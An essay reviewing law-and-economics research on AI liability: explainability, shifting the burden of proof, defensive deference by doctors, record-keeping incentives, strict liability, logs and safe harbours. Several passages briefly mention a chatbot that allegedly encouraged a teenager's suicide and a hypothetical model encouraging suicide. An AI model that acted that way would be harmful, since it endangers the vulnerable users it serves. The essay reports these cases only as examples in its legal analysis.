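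Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can strengthen or weaken the incentive to build explainable ones. If audits work equally well on every algorithm, a firm can use explainability to signal that it complies, and the regulator will audit it less. But if violations are easier to detect in explainable algorithms, the regulator may concentrate on those, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism". Firms that expect this will avoid explainable algorithms. Claimants' lawyers would likewise rather sue a company whose system and records they can use as evidence.

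In the model, the regulator must prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville say in their conclusion that requiring firms to prove their innocence would strongly increase the incentive for explainability, but they do not model this. The example above suggests they are right about the incentive. Suppose an audited firm must pay a fine unless it proves that it complied, and that a compliant firm can prove this 20% of the time with an opaque algorithm and 80% of the time with a readable one. The expected fine is then €4.2 million for the firm with the opaque algorithm and €1.2 million for a firm with a readable algorithm and 5% misconduct.

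However, €3.2 million of the opaque firm's €4.2 million is for misconduct that never happened. The original model assumes that the regulator never fines an innocent firm, so it cannot show whether the stronger incentive would be worth the cost.

### Doctors who defer to the system

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the person using the system. It compares two extreme kinds of diagnostic AI: an "Oracle" that gives an answer without reasons, and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its answer as well as another doctor would.

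A doctor who agrees with the Oracle is not liable if it is right. If it is wrong, she may share the damages with the manufacturer or avoid them. A doctor who overrules the Oracle when it is right is liable for the full damages. Suppose those are €300,000 and her share after agreeing with a wrong answer is half. If the Oracle is right with probability p, agreeing costs her (1 − p) × €150,000 on average and disagreeing costs her p × €300,000. Always agreeing therefore limits her liability whenever p is above one third, even if her own judgment would be much better for the patient. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves from lawsuits at their patients' expense.

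With the AI Colleague, the doctor can check the reasons, so she alone is liable if she accepts a bad answer. She has to choose between always agreeing and checking each answer. Wei and colleagues derive how diligent she must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, for checking to be the better choice. For a system with 70% accuracy, the threshold is 0.5 if the explanations are perfect. Their formula gives about 0.81 if the explanations are half as good, and about 0.95 if the system with those weaker explanations is 95% accurate instead. Partial explanations might therefore do little to make doctors check the accurate systems that hospitals are likely to buy. These results depend on assumed formulas, not on observations of doctors.

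Under the model, explanations move liability to the doctor, which also gives manufacturers a less admirable reason to provide them. The manufacturer would remain liable, perhaps exclusively, if an explanation misrepresented how the system reached its answer and a diligent doctor could not have noticed.

If a rule puts the burden of proof on hospitals, a hospital should be able to rebut the presumption only by showing that its doctor had the time and information to disagree with the system. If showing that the doctor had followed the system were enough, the rule would encourage doctors to defer to the system. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, uses a different model and reaches a compatible result, that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems.

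### A discount for explainability

A more direct approach would hold developers less liable the better they can explain their systems. *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025), a conference presentation listed by Lingnan University in Hong Kong, uses a game-theoretic model to support such a rule for risks that developers cannot entirely remove, such as hallucinations, in which a model states something false. Developers would demonstrate explainability on benchmarks that the industry would develop, and courts would also use the benchmarks to decide whether the harm was truly unavoidable or came from a deficient design. *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable Risks* (2025), an earlier poster, proposes the same scheme.

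One advantage of a sliding scale is that each improvement in a system's interpretability reduces what its developer pays. But under a presumption that depends on whether a system counts as opaque, the developer gains nothing from a small improvement if the system still counts as opaque afterward.

But victims would bear the cost of the discount. If a high score halves a developer's liability, a victim with €100,000 of injuries receives €50,000, even if the system's explanation was useless in that case. A readable system should make it easier to find out whether a defect caused an injury, but it is hard to see why it should also reduce the compensation when a defect did. Industry benchmarks are also a problem because the companies that would receive the discount would help decide who qualifies.

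### When mandatory explanations hurt customers

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models competition between two firms, such as lenders that use AI to assess applicants. Customers care about price, service quality and how well the firm explains its decisions. In the model, explanations cost nothing and don't reduce accuracy, so one would expect full explanations to benefit everyone.

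Laws that require firms to explain their decisions in full may not help customers, because of their effect on competition. If two competing firms explain different aspects of their decisions, each appeals to customers who prefer its kind of explanation and can charge them a little more. If the law makes both firms explain everything, this difference disappears and they have to compete on price. Both may then lose money and leave the market, leaving customers with no service.

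The title of Mohammadi and colleagues' paper overstates the case against regulation. They compare mandatory explanations with an optional scheme, in which the regulator sets a level and each firm decides whether to adopt it. If the regulator chooses the level well, the mandatory scheme generally produces at least as much total welfare. The mandate adds nothing when customers care mostly about quality, because both firms then offer explanations anyway. The harm comes from setting the required level too high.

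The paper's model leaves out accidents and lawsuits, and a burden-shifting rule would not require a company to explain anything to its customers. The company could show its evidence to a court under a protective order, so its competitors would learn nothing. The paper is therefore a weak argument against shifting the burden of proof, though it is a good one against a law that demands full explanations from everyone.

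### Ramakrishnan on the incentive not to know

Readability is only one source of evidence. Evidence also depends on what companies choose to test, record and disclose, and liability can discourage all three. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) describes this problem for the companies that develop the most advanced models.

A company that tests its model thoroughly can cite the tests as proof of care. But the tests may also help a claimant prove that the model caused the injury. They may also show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same choice about whether to test. Ramakrishnan considers the problem more worrying for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

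A developer can keep a model on its own servers, where it can log how people use it, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model the criminal used. Requiring victims to prove causation therefore rewards developers for publishing the parameters, even though that is the riskier way to release a model.

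Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve this, because a developer that is liable regardless of fault has even more to lose from evidence that its model caused harm. Under negligence law, a developer that chooses the riskier release without a good reason is at least more likely to be found at fault.

Ramakrishnan supports some help for claimants. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury should be able to infer without further evidence that the developer was negligent. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Both versions depend on what the model did rather than on whether anyone can interpret it, so they should lead to fewer payments over sound systems than a rule triggered by opacity alone.

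One objection is that claimants who do not have to prove fault will investigate less, so the public will learn less about how companies behave. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. The early lawsuits against OpenAI also suggest that claimants will investigate anyway. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, accused the company of rushing the model to market over the objections of safety researchers. Such evidence can increase the damages, so claimants have a reason to look for it.

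The possibility of bankruptcy is an argument for reversing the burden of proof instead of imposing strict liability. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it will choose the more profitable release, even if it is the more destructive one. If the developer can escape liability by proving that it took care, it still has a reason to choose the safer release.

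### Would companies keep fewer records?

The best evidence on record-keeping comes from hospitals. *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Tucker and Miller, 2012) found that US hospitals were a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records, which may improve care, after their state introduced rules that made electronic records easier to use in court.

The 2011 working paper behind the article, which covers 1994 to 2007, suggests what hospitals feared. In one case, a radiologist in Arizona opened a patient's file before testifying, and the system added a time stamp that made the record look newly altered. In another, a time stamp cast doubt on whether an anaesthetist had stayed for the whole operation. Small hospitals reacted most strongly to the rules, possibly because they were less able to afford managing the records. Miller and Tucker do not conclude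 that courts should ignore electronic records, which can also expose negligent care.

The state rules made it riskier for a company to have records without making it riskier to lack them. A presumption against companies without a proper log, like the one the EU's Expert Group proposed in 2019, would make lacking records riskier too. O'Shaughnessy likewise points out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive could have rewarded companies for thoroughly documenting their tests.

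A presumption triggered by opacity alone gives companies much less incentive to keep logs than the Expert Group's presumption, which a company can avoid by keeping them. If a company expects to lose whenever nobody can explain its model, a log will help it only when the log is enough to rebut the claim.

Tests need a slightly different rule, because a company can avoid bad results by not testing at all. Even if a claimant proves that a developer neglected a test, opacity may keep her from proving that the test would have prevented her injury. Ramakrishnan notes that American courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. Under this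 approach, skipping a test would no longer protect a developer.

A company might also run many tests and show the court only the good ones. If it relies on one test to rebut a presumption, it should have to disclose every test it ran for the same hazard, including those its lawyers commissioned. Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harmful incidents, or fail to hire independent evaluators. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can fully correct the incentive, and therefore wants regulation that requires developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. Downloaded models are another reason for such regulation, since a presumption is useless to a victim who cannot identify the defendant.

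It is unclear how much companies have to fear from electronic records. Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan point out in *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes* that no one can tell in advance whether such data will shorten or lengthen lawsuits.

### Would companies produce false explanations?

A company that can escape the presumption by explaining its system has a strong reason to offer an explanation, whether or not the explanation is true. In the example of the 100 accidents, the opaque company pays €9 million under the presumption and €0.4 million under the ordinary rule. If a court accepted any plausible explanation as proof that the system was readable, the company would save €8.6 million without changing the system. The tests of post-hoc methods showed that a convincing explanation can be entirely wrong.

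*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes how companies might have responded to the proposed AI Liability Directive. It advises deployers of high-risk systems to avoid black-box models and to publish documents that adequately explain how their systems behave. Following this advice would presumably return the burden of proving causation to the claimant. The advice is sensible, but its effect depends on who decides whether an explanation is adequate.

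When a court detects a false explanation, it has to do more than restore the presumption. Otherwise the company would pay €9 million, exactly what it would have paid without the explanation, and would lose nothing by offering one. The court could also order the company to pay for the claimant's experts, or award additional damages if the company knew that the explanation was unreliable.

An explanation should probably count only if the model behaves as the explanation predicts, which the claimant's expert could test. A company with no explanation could still rebut a narrower presumption with its logs and test records.

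Shifting the burden of proof could also weaken the incentive to build interpretable systems. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) objects that under the proposed directive, courts would check compliance with standards and not what the algorithm did. Grozdanovski raises much the same objection to EU evidence rules. If compliance documents alone can defeat a claim, companies will invest in the documents and have no reason to make their systems easier to understand.

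### Would companies choose readable but less accurate models?

A presumption that applies only to opaque systems can make a more dangerous system cheaper for its deployer than a safer one. Suppose the company could replace its opaque system with a readable one that causes 150 accidents instead of 100, and 40% of accidents would still involve a defect. Victims would prove the defect in 60% of the 60 accidents that involved one, so the company would pay €3.6 million instead of €9 million. The switch would save it €5.4 million, while the additional accidents would cause €5 million of harm. The company would save money by switching as long as the readable system caused fewer than 375 accidents.

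The example is extreme because the opaque company can rebut so few claims, but the distortion would exist even if it could rebut all 60 sound cases. It would still pay €4 million for its 100 accidents, and the readable system could cause up to 166 accidents before costing more.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) reach a similar conclusion about regulation in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They model an organisation that uses a complex algorithm for decisions such as lending or hiring, and a regulator that has somewhat different goals and can learn only a limited amount about the algorithm. Restricting the organisation to algorithms simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient if the two sides' goals don't differ too much and the best algorithm is sufficiently complex. Audits can do better if they focus on where the goals diverge, such as racial disparities or excess false positives.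 An audit tool that tries to explain the algorithm's average behaviour is generally less useful.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on consumer lending and found that complex models with targeted audits worked better than simple transparent models for both the lender and the regulator. A court could similarly require the cleaning robot's maker to show how often the robot misses strollers in front of patterned backgrounds, instead of requiring a general account of how the vision model works.

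The simplest safeguard is to let a company defeat the presumption by proving that the available readable models would have caused more harm. However, if the ordinary rule then applied in full, the company would again pay for only 10% of its defects. To avoid this, the court could apply a narrower presumption. It would not hold the choice of an opaque model against the company, but it could still presume that the company had neglected a test if the company could not produce the results.

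### What nobody has measured

No study has measured whether shifting the burden of proof makes companies build more interpretable systems. The closest is the hospital study, which measured whether hospitals bought record systems but not whether anyone could understand them.

The most important figures in the payout example are also unmeasured: how often victims prove a defect in opaque systems and in comparable interpretable ones, and how often a defendant with a sound system could rebut a presumption. If victims succeeded equally often against both kinds of system, opacity would give defendants no advantage for a new rule to remove.

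The example also assumes that every victim sues. According to a study that Wei and colleagues cite, courts in 25 EU countries handled only 547 product liability cases between 2000 and 2016, or little more than one per country each year. If only 5% of victims sued, the opaque company's expected bill under the presumption would fall from €9 million to €450,000, and the readable company's from €2.4 million to €120,000. The €330,000 difference between them might persuade a company to keep better logs, but it would not pay for much interpretability research.

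Differences between countries may eventually provide some evidence. The EU's new presumptions should help claimants more in countries such as Germany, where the usual standard of proof is high, than in countries such as Ireland, where it is lower. Researchers could compare what companies record, test and sell in the two kinds of country, much as Tucker and Miller compared American states. Developers that sell the same model everywhere will be difficult to study this way, because they will probably design it for the strictest country. Deployers such as hospitals should be easier to study, because they operate in one country and decide what to buy and which records to keep.

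## The cost to innovation, and the alternatives

A company that expects to lose lawsuits over an opaque system could make it interpretable, but it could also delay it, keep it out of risky uses or abandon it. Small firms may have the least choice, because a single lawsuit or insurance premium could cost them more than the product earns.

The most serious version of this objection is that if the law discourages cities or hospitals from using a system that is opaque but safer than people, human error will keep causing injuries that the system would have prevented. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argues in the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* that liability often blocks innovations that would reduce accidents, because it especially burdens new products with uncertain risks.

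### When liability favours the safer product

Higher liability does not always discourage innovation. The economists Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, explain why with a simple model. A firm sells an old technology, O, and decides how hard to work on a new one, N. Its best level of effort is

x = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN) · H

Here b is the profit from each technology before liability costs, r is the probability that it injures someone, and H is the expected liability cost of an injury. A higher H makes the firm work harder on the new technology if it is safer than the old one, and less hard if it is riskier.

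The model assumes that an injury costs the firm the same whichever technology caused it. A presumption that applies only to opaque systems would break that assumption. Suppose a street sweeper with a human driver has a 5% chance of injuring someone in a year, and a cleaning robot has a 2% chance. If each injury costs the contractor €30,000 in expected liability, the sweeper costs €1,500 a year and the robot €600, so the contractor has a financial reason to choose the robot. If the presumption raises the expected liability for the robot to €90,000 per injury, the robot costs €1,800 a year, and the more dangerous sweeper becomes the cheaper choice. On these invented figures, the robot loses its cost advantage once an injury it causes costs two and a half times as much as one caused by the driver.

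### Research spending and patents

Viscusi and Moore published an early large study of liability and innovation in 1993. Galasso and Luo recount that the study compared the expected cost of liability insurance with research spending at large US manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Firms with higher liability costs did more research when those costs were low or moderate, and the relationship turned negative only at very high costs. At the average cost in the sample, liability raised research intensity by about 15%. The link was mainly with research on products rather than manufacturing processes, which suggests that firms were designing safer products.

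These comparisons are between firms, so they do not prove that liability caused the extra research. Inventive firms may make products that are riskier to insure. Even if the pattern is causal, nobody knows whether a burden-shifting rule would leave AI companies in the moderate range or push them into the very high one.

Galasso and Luo later studied what happened when liability fell. Between 1985 and 2005, some US states capped the damages that patients could recover for harms such as pain and suffering. After a state introduced a cap, the number of medical device patents fell by 15% on average. The drop was largest in fields where patients were most likely to sue, but the number of patents of the highest quality did not fall. The overall drop probably occurred because doctors who worry less about lawsuits buy fewer devices that help them avoid mistakes.

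Doctors use devices but do not make them, so this study offers the closest comparison to a rule that puts the burden of proof on deployers. It suggests that hospitals with more to lose from AI errors would demand safer tools, and that vendors would respond. But doctors who wanted a better monitor could usually buy one, while hospitals cannot buy a large neural network that people can interpret.

### Five cents' worth of polymer

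The strongest evidence for the innovation objection comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what followed the 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, a maker of jaw implants. Patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the large company that had supplied the polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the business. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

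DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, because well-known failures might have reduced demand for those products. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, each category of implant technology produced about one patent a year instead of the 1.5 expected from the earlier pattern, a fall of 36%. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause.

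Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though this does not fully account for the benefit of fewer faulty implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants and their materials were not defective. Implant patenting recovered within about five years, although the industry had also found other suppliers and offered them better insurance.

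Something similar could happen in AI. The developer of a general-purpose model may sell access to thousands of start-ups, a few of which build medical tools. If one of those tools harms patients and the start-up that built it goes bankrupt, the patients will probably sue the developer. The developer might decide that medical customers bring in too little money to justify the risk, and forbid medical use.

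An exemption as broad as the one for implant materials would be too generous to AI developers. A language model may produce the advice that harms a patient, whereas DuPont's polymer did not determine how a jaw implant was shaped or fitted. DuPont lost no trials, so its case mainly shows the cost of litigation. A presumption would raise that cost if it kept blameless suppliers in court longer, but it would do less damage if they could leave the case early by producing specified evidence.

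Private aircraft are another common example. According to Viscusi, accident victims or their families sued the manufacturer after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85%. Liability costs rose sharply even as flying became safer, and by the 1990s the US industry had almost stopped production. The industry may have had other troubles too, but the example is a good argument for requiring claimants to rule out obvious human error before a court presumes a defect.

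Some commentators conclude that new technologies need protection from lawsuits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists examples of liability waivers, including those for the COVID vaccine, SpaceX rocket launches and cell phone towers. But a waiver on its own leaves the injured person to bear the loss. When Congress limited drug companies' liability for childhood vaccines in 1986, it also created a compensation system that did not require proof of fault.

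### What happens while a lawsuit lasts

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied ordinary mass lawsuits against manufacturers, rather than the unusual kind of supplier lawsuit in the implant study. They used data on 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a lawsuit was active, about seven years on average, the defendant was roughly 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less.

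The effect did not spread to other categories, even technologically similar ones. Firms did not patent less, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after a lawsuit were also safer than earlier ones. Firms may have delayed partly out of legal caution, because claimants can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective.

Galasso and Luo also found that whether reports of harmful incidents with medical devices were public substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept such reports for about 100 product categories in a database that it did not disclose. A lack of lawsuits over an opaque product may therefore mean only that victims lack information.

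Seven years is longer than the commercial life of most AI models, so a delay of that length could matter more in AI than in medical devices. But many AI developers can change their software without waiting for a regulator's approval. The study covers large firms, so it cannot show whether a small one would have survived. None of these studies examines a change in the burden of proof. They examine insurance costs, damages caps and lawsuits, and the changes they measure could be much larger or smaller than those a new presumption would cause.

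### The Commission's survey and forecast

The European Commission relied on different evidence when it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) cites a 2020 survey on what kept companies from using AI. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability, which made it the most important external obstacle. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), reports a figure of 33% for enterprises in an EU survey.

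A company may cite liability as an obstacle to adopting AI because it expects to pay too much or because it cannot tell how much it will have to pay. The European Commission emphasised this uncertainty. If each national court adapts old rules to AI in its own way, companies cannot predict their liability or insure against it properly, and small firms have no legal department. A clear rule might therefore encourage some companies to adopt AI even if it made them pay slightly more.

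The European Commission forecast that common EU measures would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the AI market. It expected most of the gain to come from greater certainty and from avoiding 27 diverging sets of national rules. The forecast supports harmonisation more than any particular burden of proof, and the Commission did not assume a full reversal. The Commission also had little experience to draw on, because most AI systems of the relevant kind were not yet on the market and no court cases had shown the problem, according to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022).

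New rules can also create uncertainty. The think tank ECIPE (2023) warned that the companion reform of product liability would make the law less certain for companies that sell technology-intensive goods. The warning seems to have been partly right, since the meaning of "likely" in the final Directive is unsettled.

### Strict liability with insurance

If the problem is uncertainty and the cost of litigation, other rules might help victims at a lower cost to innovation.

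| Rule | Main cost to companies | Who receives compensation | What the court must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer must disprove fault | Lawyers, experts and claims it cannot rebut | Victims whose claims the deployer cannot rebut | Whether the deployer took reasonable care |
| Strict liability with insurance | Premiums that cover every injury | Everyone the system injures, up to any cap | Whether the system caused the injury |
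| Mandatory logs, with a presumption if they are missing | Recording and storage | Victims with a useful log or a missing one | What a proper log would have shown |
| Safe harbour for tested systems | Testing | Mainly victims of systems that did not pass | Whether the system passed the right tests |

Of the alternatives, strict liability requires courts to understand the least about how the AI system works. The family in the stroller accident would have to prove only that the robot hit the stroller and injured the baby. In the earlier example of 100 accidents, the company would pay for all of them whether its system was opaque or readable, so it would have no reason to prefer a readable system that injured more people.

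In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2023) supports "truly strict" liability for both suppliers and professional users of certain high-risk AI systems. Hacker argues that EU product liability law only appears strict, because a claimant who alleges a defective design usually has to show that the manufacturer should have chosen a different one, which is close to proving fault. Under truly strict liability, companies would consider how much they use a system as well as how carefully they use it.

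An insurer needs only accident rates to price this liability, but Galasso and Luo point out that insurers may lack those data for a new technology and so may not offer cover. High premiums could also keep small firms out of the market.

Hacker would cap damages and subsidise small firms' insurance premiums. Small firms would also face only rebuttable presumptions during a product's first three years on the market. These measures would make the rule affordable, but they would shift some of the cost to taxpayers and victims. Someone injured by a start-up's new robot would get less help than someone injured by a large company's robot, even though people probably know less about the new robot's risks.

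Strict liability can also discourage the use of AI systems that are safer than people if people are liable only for negligence. A hospital would have to pay for every bleed its AI system missed, but only for those its doctors missed through carelessness. It might then keep using doctors even if they missed more bleeds. The problem is smaller for driverless cars in countries where a vehicle's owner is already liable without fault, because the same rule applies to cars with human drivers.

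Guerra, Parisi and Pi, in *Liability for robots II*, propose a compromise. Operators and victims would bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers would pay for accidents in which nobody was negligent, which would give manufacturers a reason to invest in safety research. The contractor would pay if its neglect of the robot's updates had caused the collision. If everyone had taken care, the manufacturer would pay, and the court would not need to find a defect in the vision model. The court might still have to decide whether a missing update made a difference, so logs and reruns would remain useful.

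### Systems that have to disappoint someone

Strict liability makes little sense for a system that ranks or rejects people. A bank that used such a system would owe damages to everyone it refused a loan, including people who could never have repaid it. Hacker therefore distinguishes two kinds of system.

**Illegitimate-harm systems** should not hurt anyone when they work correctly. Hacker's main examples are self-driving cars and medical AI. Truly strict liability would apply to the high-risk systems in this category.

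**Legitimate-harm systems**, such as those used for credit scoring, recruitment and insurance pricing, disadvantage some people even when they work perfectly. Hacker suggests that a system belongs in this group if, say, more than 20% of its outputs would cause damage even with perfect predictions. For example, if 30 of a bank's 100 applicants could not repay, a perfect system would still refuse 30%.

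For the second group, a court would presume that there was a defect or fault and that it caused the damage. The company could rebut the presumption with information about its training data, its results on fairness metrics, and how those metrics applied to the claimant. Hacker considers this a modest burden because other EU rules already require much of the information. A company with a good system would also have a reason to document and disclose it.

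The distinction is useful for identifying when a court has to judge the quality of a decision, but it does not always follow the boundaries between industries. A hospital system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is medical AI, but it probably belongs with credit scoring because somebody has to wait even if the ranking is perfect. The 20% figure also depends on how many people apply, since a bank that attracted only excellent customers could move into the stricter group without changing its software.

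Hacker would also make companies bear the consequences of choosing an unreadable model. If a bank could not show which factors generally influenced its decisions, a court should treat that information as evidence the bank ought to have had. That is reasonable if the bank can answer with outcome data. Hacker adds that a company should not be able to rebut the presumption of causation just by pointing out that every machine-learning model makes some mistakes. Otherwise the presumption would be useless in the cases lawmakers wrote it for.

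### Mandatory logs

A duty to keep logs, with a presumption only against companies that break it, is probably the cheapest of these rules for a careful firm. The firm can find out before launch what it must record, and it need not worry that a court will later demand an explanation nobody can give. Galasso and Luo suggest that manufacturers may want to record data for their own benefit, because the two sides settle more readily when they know the same facts. A supplier in DuPont's position could use a good log to show early on that its component worked properly.

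The cost of keeping records depends on how easily the system can detect an accident. A robot can save the data from the minutes around a collision and delete the rest. A system that reads head scans receives no signal when it misses a bleed, so the hospital has to keep records of every scan until patients have had time to discover any mistake.

The rule does less for victims than strict liability does. Lawmakers who choose it accept that some victims of intrinsic opacity will get no compensation, in return for a presumption that companies can avoid by their own efforts.

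### Safe harbours for tested systems

A safe harbour protects a company that has met a standard set in advance. Hacker wants regulators to replace vague requirements, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", with numerical thresholds for each use. For instance, a recruitment tool might satisfy the accuracy requirement if it was right more than 80% of the time and had an F1 score above 0.8. The F1 score falls when a tool rejects many suitable people or accepts many unsuitable ones. It is useful because a tool that rejects everyone would be 90% accurate if only one applicant in ten were suitable, but its F1 score would be zero.

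Clear thresholds would especially help small firms, which could test their systems and know whether they complied. They would also give courts an easy question to answer. But a system can pass and still treat some people badly. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and half of each group is suitable.

| | Suitable and accepted | Suitable but rejected | Unsuitable but accepted | Unsuitable and rejected |
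|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 360 | 40 | 40 | 360 |
| Women | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The tool is right about 84% of all applicants and has an F1 score of about 0.83, so it passes both tests. Yet it rejects 60% of the suitable women and only 10% of the suitable men. Hacker's thresholds cover only accuracy, so a regulator would need separate ones for discrimination. It would also have to update them as models improved. Galasso and Luo warn that agencies may know too little about a new technology to set good standards, and that rigid standards could steer research in the wrong direction.

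In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding review generally protects medical device manufacturers from liability claims under state law. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices declined after the ruling. This protection increases certainty, but it may leave a patient without a remedy if a danger becomes apparent only after approval.

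A weaker safe harbour would avoid that result. A company that passed the tests would not face the presumption, but the claimant could still sue and try to prove fault or a defect in the ordinary way. The tests would have to cover the hazard in dispute, so a company whose robot had passed only on empty streets would get no protection if the robot hit a stroller.

Hacker proposes an EU compensation fund for harm caused by defects that nobody could have discovered. It would pay people whose claims fail only because the manufacturer can use the development risk defence. The manufacturer would not be liable for these defects but would keep its incentive to prevent avoidable accidents. But a victim would still have to show that the system was defective, so the fund would need its own presumption of defectiveness for models that nobody can interpret.
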